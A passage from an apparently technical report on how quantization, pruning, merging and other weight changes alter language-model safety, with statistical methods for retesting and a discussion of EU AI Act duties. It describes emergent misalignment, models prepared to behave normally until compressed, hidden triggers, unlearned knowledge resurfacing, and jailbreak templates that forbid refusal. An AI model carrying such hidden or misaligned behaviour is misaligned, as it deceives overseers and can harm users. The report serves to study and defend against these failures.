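One possible remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues trained only the parts of the network most relevant to the targeted text, using larger steps. When they used gradient ascent and held predictions close to the original model's, the Harry Potter score stayed at about 16 after 4-bit quantization. With a different way of protecting other knowledge, however, the training also cut accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.1% to 0.2%.

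The problem hasn't gone away. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned after 4-bit quantization with every gradient-based unlearning method it tested. It proposes finding the small set of weights that supports the knowledge and changing only those. If an update of fixed overall size is spread over $m$ weights instead of all $d$, each change is on average larger by a factor of

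$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

Using 1% of the weights therefore makes each change ten times as large. The method also sets a minimum size for the changes so rounding can't erase them.

Some newer unlearning methods hold up better under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that memory of the targeted material mostly stayed low at 4 bits, although one score for knowledge of news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable to quantization. Deleting removable experts, as REX does, avoids the rounding problem for the knowledge those experts hold.

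### How large must a change be to matter?

A change to the weights has to reach a certain size before it can alter a particular output. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a lower limit for a network that chooses the option with the highest score. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, let the margin $\gamma(x;\theta)$ be the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A weight change $\Delta\theta$ can alter the choice only if

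$$\gamma(x;\theta) \le 2^{\frac{p-1}{p}}\, L_\theta\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_p$$

Here $\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_p$ is the size of the change in the weights, and $L_\theta$ limits how fast the scores can change with them. For Euclidean length, $p = 2$ and the first factor is $\sqrt{2}$. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the choice can't change.

Evans and Tanner illustrate this by pruning an image classifier and following its output for one image, where the original margin was 2.55. At 10% sparsity, the right-hand side of the bound was 1.61, below the margin, so the classifier's choice was safe. At 11%, it was 5.40, which no longer ruled out a change. The choice did not change until 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87, so the bound is a poor guide to when a change will happen.

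The guarantee also covers only one input at a time, so it can't rule out misbehaviour on an unknown trigger. $L_\theta$ has to hold for every set of weights between the old and the new, but the researchers estimated it from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, so their figures are approximate. In a language model, the bound would apply to which next token is most likely. Sampling can still pick another token, whose probability may change long before the ranking does.

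The bound also suggests why behaviour added by a small update is fragile. Suppose unlearning changes a model's most likely next token. Reversing the update would change the token back, so the new margin can't be larger than $\sqrt{2}\,L_\theta$ times the size of the update. A small update may therefore create only a slight preference for the new token. Rounding to 4 bits can move the weights much further than unlearning did, enough to overturn that preference if the movement is in the wrong direction.

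Evans and Tanner also show that someone can prepare a model to behave normally until a user compresses it.

### Emergent misalignment after merging and pruning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts. The paper reports internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" that helped control this behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment.

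Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment survives merging. They used LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Some adapters had learned to give bad medical advice and others risky financial advice, and both kinds made the model misaligned on general questions. The researchers merged them with each other or with a harmless adapter of matched size:

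| Model and merge partner | 10% partner | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, another misaligned adapter | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless adapter | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another misaligned adapter | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless adapter | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

The figures are the percentage of general misalignment that remained after merging. When both adapters were misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of their separate rates. When a misaligned adapter was merged with a harmless one, 100% is the misaligned adapter's rate before merging.

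The narrow behaviour survived merging better than the general misalignment. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the model kept only 10% of its general misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. If a clinic merged a suspect model with a harmless one and checked it with general questions about ambition, boredom and money, the model might pass and still give patients dangerous advice.

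Matching the adapters' sizes makes the gradual decline easier to measure, but developers often skip this step. Without matching, a mathematics adapter produced a similar pattern, while a strongly aligned adapter removed both the general and the narrow misbehaviour even when it made up only 10% of the merge.

Zhou and Rodolà also pruned the adapters. Keeping the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's weight changes preserved 74% of its general misalignment and 86% of its bad medical advice. For Llama, the figures were 57% and 80%. Keeping a random quarter preserved almost nothing in either model. Their method differs from ordinary pruning, which removes weights from the whole model based on their final values instead of how much fine-tuning changed them.

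The researchers conclude that the direction of the weight changes matters more than their size, but their overall strength might explain much of the result. Keeping a random half of the changes without enlarging them has, on average, about the same effect as halving the whole adapter. This method left 1% of the general misalignment, as did an equal merge with a harmless adapter. DARE, which enlarges the changes it keeps, preserved about as much misalignment as plain averaging.

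Scaling down an adapter without adding another amounts to interpolating with the original model. Zhou and Rodolà report that the general misalignment faded first here too, but they give no figures. They tested only adapters, not merges of full models, and no study appears to have tested emergent misalignment under quantization.

Pruning before fine-tuning may help prevent emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues identified weights involved in it and removed them before fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. This reduced general misalignment, even when they had identified the weights using a different subject from the one in the fine-tuning data. Removing random weights did not help, and neither did removing the weights that support harmful answers to jailbreaks.

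Small details of the training data can strongly affect such results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Much of this effect came from differences in the length of the example replies. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A test of whether misalignment survives compression should therefore use several training sets.

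### Character traits under quantization

The most direct evidence on character comes from questionnaires. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, gave six chat models a 60-item Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits. The type stayed the same in nine of the twelve 4-bit copies and four of the six 2-bit copies. Every change was between "thinking" (deciding by logic) and "feeling" (deciding by personal values).

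This is weak evidence that character survives. Four of the six original models had the same personality type, and all six 2-bit copies had it, so a damaged model that drifted towards standard agreeable answers could seem to have kept its personality. The either-or scoring can also hide a large shift on one side of the dividing line and exaggerate a small shift across it. Above all, the questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and a model that calls itself considerate may not behave that way.

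*Open Character Training* (2025) uses a better measure, a classifier that identifies a model's persona from its replies to 500 ordinary prompts. The researchers trained models to have particular personas, then told the models to drop them. Traits from fine-tuning generally lasted better than traits that came only from a system prompt.

That experiment changed the prompts but not the trained weights. A researcher could run the same classifier on quantized, pruned and merged copies of the models, with and without the instruction to drop the persona. The prompts should include choices where the trained trait has a drawback, such as whether to admit a mistake when the user would prefer reassurance, to test values as well as style.

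## Which checks should accompany each kind of change?

After an exact enlargement, a developer only has to check that the software carried out the method correctly, at least until training resumes. After any other change, the developer has to compare the altered model's behaviour with the original's. In the table, "standard tests" means harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound risky, tests of honesty and ordinary capability benchmarks:

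| Change | What the mathematics guarantees | What can change unnoticed | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact growth, before further training | The same outputs on every input, apart from rounding | The response to later training; the readings of internal monitors | Compare next-token probabilities; move or refit the monitors |
| Exact growth, after further training | Nothing while the new parts are in use | Refusals on subjects missing from the new training data | Standard tests |
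| Stacking or repeating layers | Nothing | The strength of refusal, in either direction | Standard tests, with a separate count of incoherent replies |
| Pruning | Nothing | Refusal under jailbreaks; access to stored facts | Standard tests; factual questions with and without options; refit truth probes |
| Quantization | Nothing | Which requests the model refuses; knowledge that unlearning had suppressed | Standard tests at every precision on offer; questions on unlearned subjects |
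| Running fewer experts, or deleting some | Nothing | Refusals in which the model had little confidence | Standard tests with the experts that will actually run, including prompts that discourage refusal |
| Merging models | No useful limit | Resistance to jailbreaks; safety skills other than refusal; narrow bad habits from one ingredient | Standard tests on the merge and every ingredient; a test of each safety skill |
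| Adding images or compressed text | The old outputs on plain text, if the language model's weights stay the same | Refusal of requests in the new form | Standard tests in each form, including with a blank image |

### Checking an exact enlargement

The developer runs both models on a few hundred varied samples, including chat conversations, code, text in several languages and very long documents, and compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token at each position. Comparing only the most likely token would miss some errors, such as doubled logits.

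Running the original model twice with different batch sizes shows how large rounding differences normally are. The enlarged model should differ from the original by about the same amount. Repeating the comparison with more bits per number is a sharper test, because differences due to rounding should shrink greatly while those due to a coding error should stay about the same.

The developer also has to move or refit any internal monitors, and run the standard tests once training has changed the weights.

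### Testing the model that people will use

For approximate changes, the developer should test the final file in the software that will serve it, with the same precision, number of experts, chat markers and sampling settings. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for the original. A bug in the serving program seems to have been the cause, because the same file scored much higher in another program. A developer who tested only in that other program would have missed the problem.

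Testers should present each harmful request alone and inside several jailbreak templates, including some that forbid the model to refuse. To test honesty, they should include factual questions, valid and mistaken corrections from the user, and situations that give the model a reason to lie about a fact in the prompt. They should count coherent refusals, incoherent replies and harmful answers separately.

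The scoring method has to be the same for the original model and the changed one. When *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a reply, one unaltered model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its replies were identical.

Altered models should be tested with jailbreaks as well as fixed prompts. One merged Gemma model looked safest on fixed prompts but was among the easiest to jailbreak with templates. In adaptive testing, the tester should search for new jailbreaks against each model, with the same number of attempts for each. Some jailbreaks found on the original may not work on the altered model, so reusing them could make the altered model look safer than it is.

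### Why equal averages can hide changes

Two models can have the same score and still answer many questions differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six kinds of quantization and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. As the researchers pruned more weights with Wanda or removed more of the last layers, flips increased steadily while accuracy changed little.

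Gains and losses nearly cancel even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which makes them easier to change. They measure confidence as the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the average gap for Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones.

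Suppose a model with these rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization makes 30 of the correct answers wrong and changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If about half of those 53 become correct, the model gains 26 correct answers and its score falls by only 0.4 points, even though 83 answers have changed.

Singh later found the same pattern more widely, comparing compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 combinations, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Compression can also change a model without flipping its answers. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers about images but could still shift the scores behind the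 answers.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips alone are a poor sign of damage. Rerunning an unaltered Llama model, or moving it to different software or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores. Two 8-bit versions each flipped about 9%, but only one became measurably less accurate. The researchers recommend testing whether more answers got worse than got better.

This is the right test for accuracy, but a safety tester also needs to read the replies that switched between refusal and compliance. A model that starts explaining how to make a nerve agent and stops reproducing song lyrics has become more dangerous, even if its overall rate of harmful compliance is unchanged.

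### Comparing the same prompts before and after

A paired test gives both models the same prompts and compares the results one by one. Suppose a developer tests a model on 472 harmful requests before and after pruning:

| | Pruned model safe | Pruned model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe | 395 | 30 |
| Original harmful | 12 | 35 |

The harmful compliance rate rises from 10.0% (47 requests) to 13.8% (65), a net change of 3.8 points. Only the 42 flips matter for deciding whether the rise is real. If pruning had made the model neither safer nor less safe on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. With $b$ flips to harmful and $c$ flips back, the one-sided version is

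$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For $b = 30$ and $c = 12$, $p$ is about 0.004. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 250 tests, so the rise is probably real.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the difficulty of the prompts cancels out. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 1.1 to 6.5 points. If the developer treated the two results as coming from separate sets of prompts, the interval would run from −0.3 to 7.9, and the rise could be due to chance.

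McNemar's test allows for random flips, but not for a change in batching or software that pushes many borderline requests the same way. In the tests of mixture-of-experts models, reordering the requests changed the harmful compliance rate by up to 2.75 points, or 13 of 472 requests. The net change here is 18 requests, so the developer should rerun both models a few times before drawing a firm conclusion.

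The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Putting each of 100 requests into five templates gives 500 pairs, but a model that stops refusing one request may do so in all five templates. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses five pairs of runs for each programming task, so it also reports how many tasks gained and lost. A safety tester can do the same by counting requests instead of prompts.

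### How small a change can a test rule out?

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent. Suppose a developer tests both models on 200 requests and finds that six responses change from harmless to harmful and three change from harmful to harmless. McNemar's test gives $p = 0.25$, so the developer might report no significant change. But the data are also compatible with a rise of almost four percentage points in the rate of harmful responses.

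To claim that a model is still safe enough, the developer should first choose a margin, which is the largest rise that would be acceptable. The altered model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how often the two models disagree:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{m}\right)^2 d$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the share of prompts that flip. The 1.64 limits the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a model that is exactly as safe as the original an 80% chance of passing. In the example above, 8.9% of the prompts flipped, so a two-point margin requires about 1,400 prompts, and a one-point margin requires four times as many.

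Singh uses this formula for a stricter claim, that accuracy has neither risen nor fallen by more than the margin, which requires a test in each direction. Singh gives the chance of passing as 80%, but two truly equal models would pass both tests only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores the 80% chance and raises the requirement from about 1,400 prompts to about 1,900. The sample sizes in Singh's tables are therefore too small by more than a quarter.

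Developers rarely set a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Choosing one afterwards defeats its purpose, because a developer can always pick a margin that the result satisfies. The margin should depend on the potential harm. A rise of two points might be tolerable for insults but not for help with biological weapons.

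For the most serious requests, a developer may want no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%, so a developer who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million such requests could give 10,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

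### What a clean result leaves open

These figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test, so they can't rule out a hidden trigger that none of the test requests contains.

These checks also cannot show how the model will respond to later training. If customers will fine-tune the model, the developer can first fine-tune the original and the altered copy on the same harmless data and compare their refusals. The result may not hold for other training data.

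### Who has to test?

European law requires much more from a company that alters its own model than from one that alters somebody else's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the AI Act, count a provider's own quantized or merged versions of a model as the same model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

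A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Pruning uses far less compute than this threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Running 128 calibration texts of 2,048 tokens through the model takes about $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. Even distilling the model into one half its size on 94 billion tokens would use less than 2% of the threshold.

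Merging involves no training, so a merge could reach the threshold only if the computation behind the ingredient models counted too.

The European Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably change the model significantly. But a modification far below it can do so too, since removing about 3% of a Llama 2 model's weights destroyed its refusals. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who made such a change as a provider. This seems unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and mentions only the computation rule. It adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

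Other parts of the Act may still apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification turns an AI system into a high-risk one may become its new provider. This depends on the system's risk category, not on how much computation the change took.

The most detailed rules on retesting are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Each company that signs must have a safety framework that sets trigger points for lighter tests, which can be automated, during the model's life. If a deliberate change materially alters the model's capabilities or tendencies, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

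This rule can help only if the company notices such a change. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computation at run time as example causes, but not pruning, quantization or merging. A company could close this gap by requiring at least a short safety test after every change to the weights, the precision or the number of active experts.

The Code also relaxes some reporting duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A pruned model that had lost its refusals could still meet this condition by becoming less capable. Another condition excludes models with known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk, but a company that hasn't tested refusal may not know that it has weakened. The company should therefore measure refusal before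 relying on this exemption.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

Whoever makes the last change is usually best placed to test the model, whatever the law requires. If an operator halves the number of active experts, for example, the original developer may never hear of it.

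### Full retesting or a lighter check?

Fully retesting every variant would be expensive. A developer who offers three model sizes at four precisions and two levels of sparsity has 24 files to test, and adaptive attacks take many attempts per request. The tests would often find no problem, since 4-bit storage usually leaves compliance with harmful requests unchanged or lowers it. Compression also alters models less than it used to. In Singh's data, recent quantized models from one company typically flipped 4.8% of answers, compared with 13.7% for older models quantized by volunteers.

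Testing only the quantized copies that look damaged isn't safe, because some lose much of their refusal while their text quality holds up. Approving a method instead of each file is also risky, because two files made by the same method can behave differently. Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of them, using a different random sample of calibration texts was enough to change which method scored higher. However, Singh measured accuracy, not refusal.

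A reasonable compromise is to run the paired test on every file and save adaptive testing for files that fail, files that many people will use, and the first file made by a new method. With 24 files and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the developer should expect about one false alarm, so a file that fails should get a second test on new prompts before the developer rejects it.

Choosing prompts carefully also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran an unaltered model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions captured 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions caused. A safety tester could concentrate on requests that the original model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, but should keep the most dangerous requests even if the original always refuses them. Failure rates on these requests would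 be higher than in ordinary use, so they are useful only for comparing models.

The original developer can make testing easier for everyone else by publishing the prompts and the label for each reply, but not the harmful replies. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on. With those labels, a hospital that prunes a downloaded model could run the same prompts on its own copy and count how many labels changed, without hardware large enough to run the original.
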